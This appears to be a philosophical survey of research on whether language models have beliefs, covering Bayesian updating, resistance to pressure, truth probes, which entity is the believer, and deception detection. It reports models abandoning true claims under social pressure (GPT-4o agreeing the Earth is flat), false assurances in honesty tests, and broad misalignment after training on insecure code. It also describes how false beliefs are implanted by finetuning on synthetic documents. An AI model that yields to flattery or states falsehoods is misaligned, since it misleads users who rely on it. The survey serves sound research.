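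Other experiments compare a model's credences with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that credences from separate conversations were often incoherent. The probabilities of competing answers didn't add up to 1, a claim could get a higher probability than something it entailed, and two descriptions of the same possibility could get different probabilities. Within a single dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent. When models didn't write out their reasoning, they also updated badly on evidence, even in a simple setting where the correct answer could be calculated exactly.

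In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) focus on updating. They measure the "information processing gap", their term for how far a change in a model's credences departs from the change that Bayes' theorem requires. They tried several ways for models to take in evidence. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

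The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation. This can happen when a model's assumptions about the evidence are wrong. Suppose a model gives cable 3 a 5% chance of being corroded, and assumes that a scanner flags 80% of corroded cables and 10% of sound ones. If the scanner flags the cable, Bayes' theorem gives a credence of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30. But if the scanner really flags only 4% of sound cables, the right figure is about 0.51. A model that answered "50%" would then be more accurate than one that applied Bayes' theorem, even though its answer would be incoherent with its own assumptions.

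Correct updating can also be too easy to be informative. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude reached conclusions close to those implied by their own starting credences and views of the evidence. In a related experiment in the paper, though, GPT-4o treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses in 99% of its answers. Bayes' theorem then requires certainty in the other hypothesis, whatever the starting credence.

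Pal and colleagues, whose work Yamin and colleagues discuss, tested whether models bet in line with their stated credences. Often they did not. A model could say an event was likely and then bet against it. Pal and colleagues also tested how models update on evidence, and found that a model's new stated credence could differ by as much as 30% on average from the correct update of its earlier credence. Even models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task showed such inconsistencies.

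### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments measure different things. Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's various answers about one proposition reflect a single number. Chen and colleagues test whether that number changes correctly, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* also tests whether the numbers for related propositions fit together. The model with credences of 0.80 and 0.40 about the cable could bet on each proposition according to its credence. Its behaviour would be predictable, but a bookmaker could still take its money by selling it both bets.

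The studies also differ in whether models reasoned before answering. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning first in all their prompts, while the models that updated poorly in *From Prompts to Posteriors* answered without reasoning. Reasoning first may have led a model to work out a probability and then apply the stated threshold. The high scores in Smolin and Wilder's study may therefore show how well models reason from a number once they have one, and be weaker evidence about credences that exist before any reasoning.

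Size and general capability explain some of the remaining differences. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured credences through token probabilities and found that larger models updated more coherently. Yamin and colleagues, and Smolin and Wilder, also found the best results in the strongest models. Bryan Wilder is an author of both of these last two papers, so they are not fully independent.

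The disagreement over bets is harder to explain away. Pal and colleagues found models betting against their own stated credences, while Smolin and Wilder could predict the best models' bets from the credences those models stated. Newer models may be better at betting consistently with their stated credences, or the results may differ because Smolin and Wilder stated the exact payoffs and asked for reasoning. Giving both sets of bets to the same models, with and without reasoning, would help decide between these explanations.

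Verbalised probabilities may also be less reliable over a series of decisions than in a single one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined games in which a model has to work out an opponent's strategy over several rounds. In the early rounds, updates in the model's internal states followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than updates in its stated probabilities. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that models choose as if they gave definite weights to the features of their options, but can only partly report which features drive their decisions. A chatbot might therefore state a probability of corrosion that predicts its repair advice very well, but still give the wrong reasons for that advice.

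## Whether a language model's beliefs are stable, and whose they are

Suppose a chatbot's answers to an engineer are all consistent with a high credence that cable 3 is corroded. She might still get a different answer if she reworded her question, argued with the chatbot, started a new conversation, or came back after the company had retrained the model. A believer doesn't need to be equally stable in all four ways.

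### Evidence and flattery

Ana and Ben are inspectors who both believe that cable 3 is sound. Ana reads a new scan that shows deep corrosion and changes her mind. Ben has lunch with a contractor who wants the repair work. The contractor remarks that a man of Ben's experience must have spotted the corrosion, and Ben agrees that he has. Both inspectors have replaced a false belief with a true one, but Ben would have changed his mind whatever the cable's condition, while Ana would have kept her original belief if the scan had been clean.

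Ben did have a belief before lunch, although he gave it up for a bad reason. But if he spent all day agreeing with whoever had spoken to him last, we would start to doubt that he believed anything about the cable. So a believer needs some resistance to pressure, and a rational believer needs more. P-stability doesn't measure this resistance, because it concerns how probable a proposition is given further information.

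Stability across rewordings is more essential to belief. The content of a belief is a proposition, so someone who accepts that the cable is corroded but denies that rust has eaten into it has no clear belief about the cable. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites tests in which Moore and colleagues reworded and translated questions. They found that models were fairly consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones.

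People also need their beliefs to last from one conversation to the next so that they can plan. Whether a chatbot needs this depends on whether the same believer takes part in both conversations. Retraining a chatbot is more like educating a person. Someone's belief about corrosion doesn't have to survive a good course on the subject, but it should survive a course on accountancy.

### Arguing a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

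Sokol and colleagues looked for core beliefs, which are commitments that many other beliefs depend on, by testing resistance to argument and social pressure. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4, for example, would disrupt all counting and measurement. They expect a believer to keep such a belief even when she can't answer an argument against it. Most people who hear Zeno's argument that a flying arrow never moves can't say what is wrong with it, but still believe that arrows move.

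The experiment used five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation began with one of these claims, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure:

- They attacked the model's claim to knowledge, for instance by arguing that it only repeats its training data.
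- They appealed to a relationship, asking the model to trust a friend over anonymous texts.
- They used its earlier concessions against it.
- They described its habits of arguing, such as conceding a point and then finding a graceful way out.

A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement. It did not count as giving way if it admitted uncertainty but still affirmed the truth, or if it explicitly framed its answer as hypothetical.

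All eight models in the October 2025 group, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, abandoned their original positions, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to a relationship were enough to cause this. After a user asked GPT-4o to lean on him, it agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some resisted the appeals to friendship and rejected their premises, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But the researchers still got every model to change its position, usually by attacking its claim to knowledge. The most resistant models changed only after the researchers had described how they were arguing. Developers have since released newer models, which may be harder to persuade.

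Sokol and colleagues don't report how often the models gave way. They ran each model five times on each claim, and a single failure was enough to count against the model. They also set the temperature to zero, so the program always picked the most probable token. Five runs of the same script are then closer to one test repeated than to five separate tests. The March 2026 preprint of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* nevertheless concluded that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The later version concludes only that the models did not reliably protect these five beliefs under these conditions.

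The results also combine models that suspended judgement with models that endorsed the falsehood, although these are very different failures. One of the researchers' arguments was that if the training data had mostly denied the claim, the model would deny it with the same confidence. That is a reasonable worry, as it would be for someone who had learned all her geography from books. But it applies equally to every claim, so it gives no reason to believe in a flat Earth rather than a round one. A model that suspends judgement may be taking the argument too far, but something else must have persuaded a model that asserts the Earth is flat.

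According to Sokol and colleagues, none of the models that gave in took the option of keeping its belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. They expect people would do this more often, but they did not test people with the same script. A person might also agree that the Earth is flat just to get away from a persistent stranger. The models may have been playing along similarly, and GPT-4o's reply does read like the opening of a fable. The prompts demanded sincere agreement, but a model that pretended without saying so would have produced the same text.

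### Separating pressure from evidence

A model that never changed its answer would pass this test, but it would also ignore Ana's scan. To find out whether a model gives way to pressure or responds to evidence, we need to keep the claim the same and vary the challenge. Suppose a chatbot has concluded that cable 3 is sound. In 100 conversations the engineer only insists that it is corroded, and in another 100 she also supplies a scan. If the chatbot changes its answer 60 times without the scan and 65 times with it, it is responding mostly to her insistence. If the figures are 5 and 90, it is responding mostly to the scan.

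Sokol and colleagues ran something like the first half of this experiment, since their challenges included no evidence about the particular claim. The studies of Bayesian updating described earlier resembled the second half, because they supplied evidence without social pressure. Success in one half doesn't guarantee success in the other. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Wilie and colleagues in which even large models did little better than chance at revising conclusions given new information. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

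Models probably also give way to pressure for a reason unrelated to evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots tend to agree with whatever position a user expresses, probably because human raters preferred agreeable answers during training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported work on reducing this tendency, which might explain why the newer models held out longer, though Sokol and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They suggest testing whether the models also resist when the kind of pressure or the claim was not covered in training. If they don't, they have learned only to recognise a few familiar forms of pressure.

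### Implanting false beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs on purpose and measured how deep they went. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

- Prompting gives the model a set of standing instructions that argue for the false claim. The researchers had another model write 20 versions and used the most convincing.
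- Mechanistic editing alters selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new answer, such as 450 in place of 350.
- Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on text from an imaginary world where the claim is true. For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested the depth of the belief in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they checked whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the model that someone had trained it on something false and asked what it actually believed, and they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they checked whether truth probes classified the claim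 as true.

Prompted models used the false claims in their work but often dropped them when challenged. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Training on documents worked much better, though the results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | After training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and even the strictest probes could not tell such claims from truths |
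| A conceivable earlier event | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour | Held, and the strictest probes missed three out of five |
| A technical falsehood that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held, but the strictest probes could detect it |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed when challenged, and the strictest probes could detect it |

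The success with events in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original model already tended to treat them as plausible. The results for claims about earlier events and technical matters are better evidence, because the model had to give up something it had learned.

The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. If a physics student did this, we would hesitate to say which law she believed, and a dispositionalist could call it an in-between case.

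Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they gave similar results for prompted claims, which the models often abandoned when challenged. So an ordinary truth probe can classify a claim as true even when the claim is not a stable belief.

For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any single direction that separated the false claims from the true ones. Finding one doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text.

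In the debates, the opponent was right, so holding firm showed that a model's false belief was entrenched, not that the model was rational. A woman who grew up with a forged encyclopedia may sincerely believe that cakes bake at 450°F, because this fits everything she has read, but four rounds of good arguments should at least make her less sure. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on six beliefs implanted in another model, Qwen3 32B. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

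Most people would also change their minds after reading forty thousand documents that all agreed, so changing under this kind of retraining is not a defect in a believer. Training on one subject can also affect answers about others, which is harder to excuse. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a model that researchers trained to write insecure code. The model then gave violent and anti-human answers to unrelated questions, even though insecure code is not evidence about any of them.

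### Truth directions that flip

A model's internal states can also change during a conversation, while its weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a truth probe on a version of Google's Gemma 3. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded the model's activations for both answers. They then calculated a margin by adding up, over all the questions,

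φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer),

where φ is the probe's score. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later swap, it subtracts 3, and the probe now classifies the wrong answer as the true one.

The margin became negative when a user announced that it was opposite day and the conversation included a couple of reversed answers. This might only mean that the probe had found a direction for the expected answer rather than the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to track the facts even when the expected answers were reversed.

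They then gave the model two conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout. For questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, it became negative, even though other models had produced the conversations. Science fiction clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

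In another test, two language models debated whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the model's representations began to swing back and forth.

The truth direction may represent what is true according to the current speaker in the debate, rather than what the model itself believes. If it represented the model's own beliefs, the model would have kept changing its mind, and people don't usually adopt their opponent's view each time she speaks. Lampinen and colleagues also find their results consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests. In that case, a probe might be detecting what a character believes, and we would still need to ask whether anything else in the system believes it.

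### Model, thread or character

The question of which thing has the belief is usually called the individuation problem. In the paper that introduces quasi-beliefs, Chalmers compares several candidates for what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. He wants a single system that actually processes our messages, lasts through a conversation, and has reasonably coherent quasi-beliefs, which should be the ones it appears to have.

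The model itself, meaning the architecture and the weights, is a poor candidate by these standards. It is an abstract object that stays the same while the conversation changes, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of quasi-beliefs fits it. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once. An instance fits better, because it belongs to one conversation wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models mid-conversation, for example to use a reasoning model for a hard question. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

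*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) objects that this account deals mostly with mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, the study of conscious experience. The objection matters here if Smithies is right that believers need the capacity for consciousness, because we could not use any of Chalmers's standards to identify which candidate had it.

Jonathan Birch argues that nothing lasts through a conversation with a chatbot. He says that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more forward. For every token, the network stores internal results that it uses when it processes later tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens when it processes the 101st.

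Some of what these links carry looks like a plan. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had produced any of the second line, which ended in that word. If a different model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the stored results, and it might have chosen "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings in a new mind, so they prefer instances to threads. They think an instance can survive a move to another server, because the same model rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript.

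They also take characters more seriously than Chalmers does. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise in different conversations and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is the clearest example. Another is a character Chalmers calls Aura, which presents itself as conscious and tends to appear after long conversations about the chatbot's experience. Lu and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one such conversation and found that the activations drifted steadily away from the pattern typical of the assistant. When the researchers prevented the drift, the model stopped claiming to be conscious.

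Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the chatbot had taken on the character Aura. They edited the results that the network had stored for the chatbot's earlier messages, shifting them towards the assistant character, and left the text alone. They asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a ghost in the machine without the edit and a language model with it. So the character depends at least partly on the stored results, not only on the words in the transcript.

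This gives Beckmann and Butlin two further candidates for the mind. One is a character within a single conversation, so that a mind ends when another character takes over. The other is a character wherever it appears in a given model, so that every conversation with Aura involves the same mind. Both views, especially the second, need fairly sharp boundaries between characters, and the evidence for such boundaries is preliminary. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among these two views and the view that the mind is the instance.

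### How the choice changes the verdict

If the same chatbot gives opposite answers about cable 3 in two conversations, this could be an unstable belief or an ordinary disagreement, depending on who the believer is. The table is based on the assumption that there is a believer of some kind and that the same character appears in both conversations.

| Believer | Opposite answers in two conversations | A new character takes over and reverses the answer | A new model takes over and reverses the answer |
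|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One believer has conflicting beliefs | One believer changes its mind | A new believer disagrees |
| Instance | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind | A new believer disagrees |
| Thread | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind | One believer changes its mind |
| Character in one conversation | Two believers disagree | A new believer disagrees | A new believer disagrees |
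| Character across conversations | One believer has conflicting beliefs | A new believer disagrees | A new believer disagrees |

Beckmann and Butlin don't think the conflicting beliefs in the last row are a serious problem. They compare them to the beliefs a person has at different times, which can conflict because she has had different experiences. But a person can usually remember what she used to think and ask why she changed her mind. The chatbot in one conversation can't find out what it concluded in the other unless someone, such as the engineer, gives it access.

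Stability under retraining also depends on what the believer is. A model with new weights is strictly a different model, so if the believer is a model or an instance, retraining replaces the believer. We can still ask whether the new model agrees with the old one, as we might ask about an inspector and her successor. Other candidates for the believer could survive retraining, such as the lineage, which is one of six ways to draw the boundaries of an AI self in a study described in *This Is So Claude!* (2026).

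When GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, the instance seemed to give up a belief. If the believer is the model, this was an exception among many conversations in which it gives the right answer. If the believer is a character, the assistant may never have changed its mind, because another character had taken over. But we could explain away any amount of instability by inventing a new character for every reversal, so we need independent evidence that the character changed, such as the drift in activations that Lu and colleagues found.

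The answer may not be the same for every belief. General knowledge, such as the capital of France, comes from the weights and is fairly stable across conversations. A belief about cable 3 comes from a document in the context, or from reasoning about it, which can differ between instances, as Smolin and Wilder found. It seems natural to attribute general knowledge to the model and the belief about cable 3 to the instance. But the chatbot has to use both together, since it needs general knowledge about rust to understand the scan. The instance has access to both, which is a reason to treat it as the believer in most ordinary conversations.

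### When a false statement is a lie

A person lies only if she says something she believes to be false. To build a detector for lies or deception in AI systems, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that these examples don't yet exist, largely because it is hard to establish what a model believes.

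Many studies test what a model believes in one context and assume that it still believes this in another. If it then contradicts itself, they count the second statement as a lie. This assumption may not hold for a chatbot as it does for Ben, who can't plausibly forget his own name overnight. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it identified itself as Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. They suggest that the instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

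Lewis Smith and his colleagues think it is unlikely that Gemini was just following its instructions very faithfully, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently in tests from MASK, a set of scenarios that other researchers designed to measure honesty. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini gave a false assurance, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, like the narrator of a thriller. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. MASK counts the false assurance as dishonest, but if the model took itself to be writing fiction, it may not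 have been trying to deceive anyone.

Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues that supports a distinction between these cases. Models that convincingly played historical figures kept most of their representations of what is true, whereas training on insecure code or similar material changed those representations more widely. Lampinen and colleagues found that representations changed during role-play too, but mainly for questions about the topic of the conversation. So even when we know that a model is playing a part, we still need to find out whether its representation of the particular claim has changed.

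Researchers could implant a belief in a model and then train the model to deny it, but they would have to check that the belief had taken hold. The case of gravity shows that a belief can take hold in one task and not in another. Asking the model directly is usually a good check, but not when it may be lying about that belief. Researchers then have to infer what it believes from its answers in other contexts, which is the problem that implanting the belief was meant to avoid.

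Deception is easier to identify in animals than in chatbots because we know roughly what animals want, such as food or safety, and can work out what they believe from what they do. We are unsure of both a chatbot's goals and its beliefs, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are the things it says. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying systems that do more than talk, although they warn that the behaviour of these systems is often just as hard to interpret.

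The best evidence that a chatbot lied would be a contradiction within a single instance, because neither a different context nor a different believer could explain it. Suppose a chatbot has the scan in its context, writes in its reasoning that cable 3 is corroded, orders a replacement, and then tells the engineer that the cable is sound. The written reasoning might not reflect what caused its answer, but it would be hard to explain why the chatbot ordered a new cable if it believed what it told the engineer.

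## What the two accounts imply for artificial systems

Researchers who suspect a chatbot of lying first have to find out what it believes. Neither Leitgeb's theory nor Martin Smith's is enough for this, because Leitgeb describes an ideally rational agent and Smith describes justification, and neither establishes whether a particular system believes anything.

Interpretationism and functionalism each provide a premise that connects rational belief with having beliefs, but adding either one goes beyond Leitgeb's and Smith's accounts.

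### Interpreting the system as rational

The argument from interpretationism runs as follows:

1. A system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.
2. The best interpretation makes the system as rational as its behaviour allows.
3. A rational believer's beliefs meet Leitgeb's conditions.
4. So, as far as its behaviour allows, a system has beliefs that meet Leitgeb's conditions.

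This would help when we know a system's credences but not its outright beliefs. Suppose a chatbot's bets show that it shares the engineer's credences about her bridge, which are high for each part being sound and slightly lower for both being sound. The argument favours interpreting the chatbot as believing all three propositions or none of them, rather than as believing that each part is sound but not that both are.

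But actual believers often don't meet Leitgeb's conditions. Suppose the handbook's author sincerely stands by each of her 500 statements and also says that at least one is wrong. An interpreter who insisted on closure would have to say that she doesn't believe some of what she sincerely says. The best interpretation must sometimes assign irrational beliefs, so Leitgeb's conditions can only help us choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour about equally well.

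Sometimes an interpreter should stop looking for beliefs. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the strange behaviour of language models with a problem social scientists face when studying other cultures. They argue that the pragmatic methods of social science can help us recognise when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot what caused a crack and lists some possible causes, and the chatbot always names the first one. We could credit it with a peculiar belief about lists, but a habit it acquired in training explains its answers better, so they are no evidence that it believes anything about the crack.

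We could replace Leitgeb's conditions in the argument with Smith's. If a chatbot has an inspection certificate in its context and outputs what the certificate states, it is natural to interpret the chatbot as believing what the certificate supports. But the man who decided by coin toss that the bridge was safe had a belief without such support, so Smith's condition is also only a guide.

### Doing the work of a belief

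On the functional reading, a stably high credence is a belief because it does what beliefs do. Ma and Valton (2023) suggest in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* that an agent that believes a proposition is disposed to reason and act in ways that are rationally consistent with its being true. They cite several philosophers, including Leitgeb, who define belief differently, but don't choose between their views. Ma and Valton would be content to speak of "belief-like states" if current AI systems lack the agency that belief requires.

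Leitgeb's theory gives this reading some support, because choices based on beliefs that meet his conditions match choices based on credences, at least when every option simply succeeds or fails.

However, two robots could have the same stable credence of 0.90 that a bridge is safe and use it differently. The first includes the 0.90 in every calculation and keeps a second route in reserve. The second stores "safe", discards the number and plans only for the bridge. Only the second robot treats the question as settled, which is much of what outright belief adds to credence. We would therefore have to check how a system uses a stable credence before calling it a belief.

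The functional reading doesn't help with Smith's account, because normic support is a relation between evidence and a proposition, and a state can play the role of a belief even if no evidence supports it.

### Three causes of a crack

Even if a chatbot has beliefs and credences, Leitgeb's theory can have surprising results. Suppose the chatbot is certain that exactly one thing cracked a bridge's deck, and has credences of 0.45 in frost, 0.35 in overloading and 0.20 in bad concrete. Leitgeb doesn't discuss this case, but we can apply his test to it.

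If an engineer asks which of the three causes was responsible, "frost" fails the test because its probability, 0.45, is less than the combined 0.55 of the other two. "Frost or overloading" passes because even overloading, the less probable of the pair at 0.35, is more probable than the third cause at 0.20. The chatbot may therefore believe that the cause was frost or overloading. If she asks only whether it was frost, there are just two possibilities, and "it was not frost" passes by 0.55 to 0.45. The chatbot may then believe that it was not frost.

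Together, these beliefs imply that overloading was the cause, although the chatbot's credence in this is only 0.35. When asked further yes-or-no questions, it may also believe that the cause was not overloading (0.65) and not bad concrete (0.80), even though it is certain that one of the three was to blame.

Attributing these beliefs to the chatbot could be the mistake if changing the question also changed its credences. A chatbot that had a credence of 0.45 in frost on the first question and 0.30 on the second would have inconsistent credences, whatever we said about its beliefs. The engineer could also mistake a guess for a belief. If she makes the chatbot name a single cause, it should answer "frost", and if she asks whether frost was the cause, it should answer "probably not". These answers are compatible because the most likely of three causes can still have a probability below 0.5.

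If the credences stay the same, the conflict comes from letting the threshold fall. The threshold can be 0.80 for the first question, but it has to drop to 0.55 before the chatbot can believe that the cause was not frost. Leitgeb's theory allows this drop but doesn't require it. With a threshold of 0.80 throughout, the chatbot would believe that the cause was frost or overloading, and suspend judgement about whether it was frost. A designer could therefore avoid the conflict by fixing the threshold, but with finer partitions a fixed threshold would often have to be close to 1.

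The shifting beliefs also do no harm if separate instances answer the two questions, since each has consistent beliefs. But if one instance answers both in a single conversation, its first answer is still in its context when it considers the second question, so it should keep considering all three causes and not conclude that frost wasn't to blame. An agent that stored both conclusions and investigated only overloading would be making a mistake. Leitgeb's theory has no exact rule for when one question ends and another begins, so the agent's designer would have to supply one.

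### Credences that add up to too much

Leitgeb's theorem also assumes that credences obey the probability axioms, which language models often violate. Suppose the engineer asks about each cause separately, and the chatbot gives 0.45 to frost, 0.35 to overloading and 0.40 to bad concrete, for a total of 1.20.

To test "frost or overloading", we compare the less probable of the two, 0.35, with the probability that neither was the cause. That probability is 0.40 if we use the chatbot's credence in bad concrete, so the proposition fails the test. It is 0.20 if we subtract 0.45 and 0.35 from 1, so the proposition passes. The two methods always agree when credences are coherent.

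With the subtraction method, every pair of causes passes:

| Proposition | Lower credence in the pair | Remainder by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Frost or overloading | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Frost or bad concrete | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Overloading or bad concrete | 0.35 | 0.25 |

No cause belongs to all three pairs, so a chatbot that believed all three propositions would have contradictory beliefs about a single question. Leitgeb's theory rules this out for anyone with coherent credences, but not for this chatbot.

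We could rescale the credences to add up to 1, which gives about 0.38, 0.29 and 0.33. The strongest P-stable proposition is then "frost or bad concrete". But this may only be what a corrected version of the chatbot should believe. To attribute the belief to the chatbot itself, we would want evidence that the rescaled credences predict its decisions better than the original ones.

The chatbot may still have credences. Rosa allows that a system can be uncertain about a conjunction even if it combines probabilities incorrectly, as long as it doesn't give the conjunction a probability of 0 or 1. But we no longer have a safe way to get from its credences to a consistent set of beliefs.

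### Stability and insistence

Coherent credences don't guarantee resistance to pressure either. If the partition covers only the condition of a cable, P-stability takes no account of what users say about the cable.

Suppose a chatbot has a credence of 0.90 that cable 3 is sound, and the only alternative is that it is corroded. "The cable is sound" is then P-stable. Now a user insists that the cable is corroded. How much this should matter depends on when users insist on such things:

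- Suppose users would insist in 60% of cases where the cable is corroded and 5% where it is sound. Their insistence is good evidence, and the chatbot's credence that the cable is sound should fall to 0.43. On a partition that also distinguishes whether the user insists, "the cable is sound" was not P-stable to begin with.
- Suppose users would insist in 20% of cases whatever the cable's condition. Their insistence is worthless as evidence, and the credence should stay at 0.90. "The cable is sound" is P-stable on the finer partition too.

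The chatbot might still give way in the second case. P-stability describes how its credence would change if it updated by conditionalization, but a chatbot disposed to please the user, through training or otherwise, may not update that way. Some of the models that gave up 2 + 2 = 4 may not have updated by conditionalization.

Leitgeb's theory also does not imply that a system should resist all misleading information. A chatbot that reads a skilfully forged scan should become less confident that the cable is sound, as a careful engineer would.

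### A face match and a thermometer

On Smith's account, a system can be extremely accurate and still lack the right kind of support for a belief. Suppose a face-matching system reports that a man in a photograph is Joe, and 99.9% of the matches it reports are correct. Suppose also that a thermometer reads 20°C, and such thermometers are right to within a degree 99.5% of the time.

If the room is at 15°C, we would look for an explanation, such as a leak in the thermometer or a draught from a window. The reading therefore normically supports the proposition that the room is at about 20°C. If the man isn't Joe, there may be no explanation except that the system gets one match in a thousand wrong. In that case, the match supports only the proposition that he is very probably Joe, even though the match is more likely to be correct than the thermometer's reading.

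But we can't tell from the 99.9% figure why the system makes mistakes. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, apply Smith's account to software in court. They note that when normic support misleads us, it is typically because something has interfered, such as a malfunction or unusual conditions. A face-matching system might make mistakes only because of blurred photographs, disguises or damaged files. Its matches would then resemble thermometer readings.

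Other mistakes could happen while everything is working normally. Many systems report a match when the similarity score for two faces passes a threshold, and occasionally two strangers will pass it in good light. Their resemblance is a weak explanation for the mistake, because among millions of people some strangers are bound to look alike, just as some lottery ticket is bound to win. A thermometer can have the same problem if random electronic noise makes one reading in 200 wrong. So Smith's account doesn't automatically favour simple instruments over neural networks, and we have to find out how each device goes wrong.

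Schmidt and colleagues reach different conclusions about different programs. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him at high risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information, but Schmidt and colleagues argue that if someone with a high score stayed out of trouble, this would need no special explanation. It would need one if his mother, who knew him well, had described years of worsening drug use and crime. They argue that DNA comparison software can sometimes provide normic support, and they think face recognition raises similar issues.

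Holm (2023) is more sceptical in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*. On Holm's view, a typical algorithm assigns a person to a group with similar features and reports how common some property is in that group. One example is a program that examines images of diabetic patients' retinas for signs of an eye disease. Holm compares the program's evidence to the evidence against a prisoner who was one of 100 in a yard when 99 of them attacked a guard.

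The comparison seems hasty, because the prisoner would have been in the yard whether or not he joined the attack, whereas the disease causes the damage visible in the patient's own retina. If an image showed severe damage but the eye was healthy, the mismatch would need explaining. A doctor who receives only a score of 8 out of 10 may have merely statistical evidence, but a doctor who sees the damage in the image has more than that.

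### Learning from frequencies

How a system acquired an ability doesn't settle what supports a particular answer, so a language model that learned from how often words appear together isn't necessarily limited to statistical support. People learn from repeated experience that matches light when struck, and they don't have to treat this as a mere statistic. Schmidt and colleagues argue similarly that predictions can have normic support even when the people making them rely partly on correlations.

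A chatbot with no documents in its context answers that Paris is the capital of France. Thousands of texts in its training data state this because their writers knew it. If it were false, the agreement between those texts would need explaining. The chatbot also answers that Bridge 12 can carry 40 tonnes, because most bridges of that type can. If Bridge 12 were an exception, nothing would need explaining. The chatbot learned from frequencies to give both answers, but only the first goes back to evidence that normically supports it.

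The chatbot no longer has those texts, so a sceptic can object that they are not its evidence. But most people seem justified in believing that Paris is the capital of France, even though they can't remember how they learned it. If memory can preserve their justification, the sceptic needs to explain why a model's weights could not do the same.

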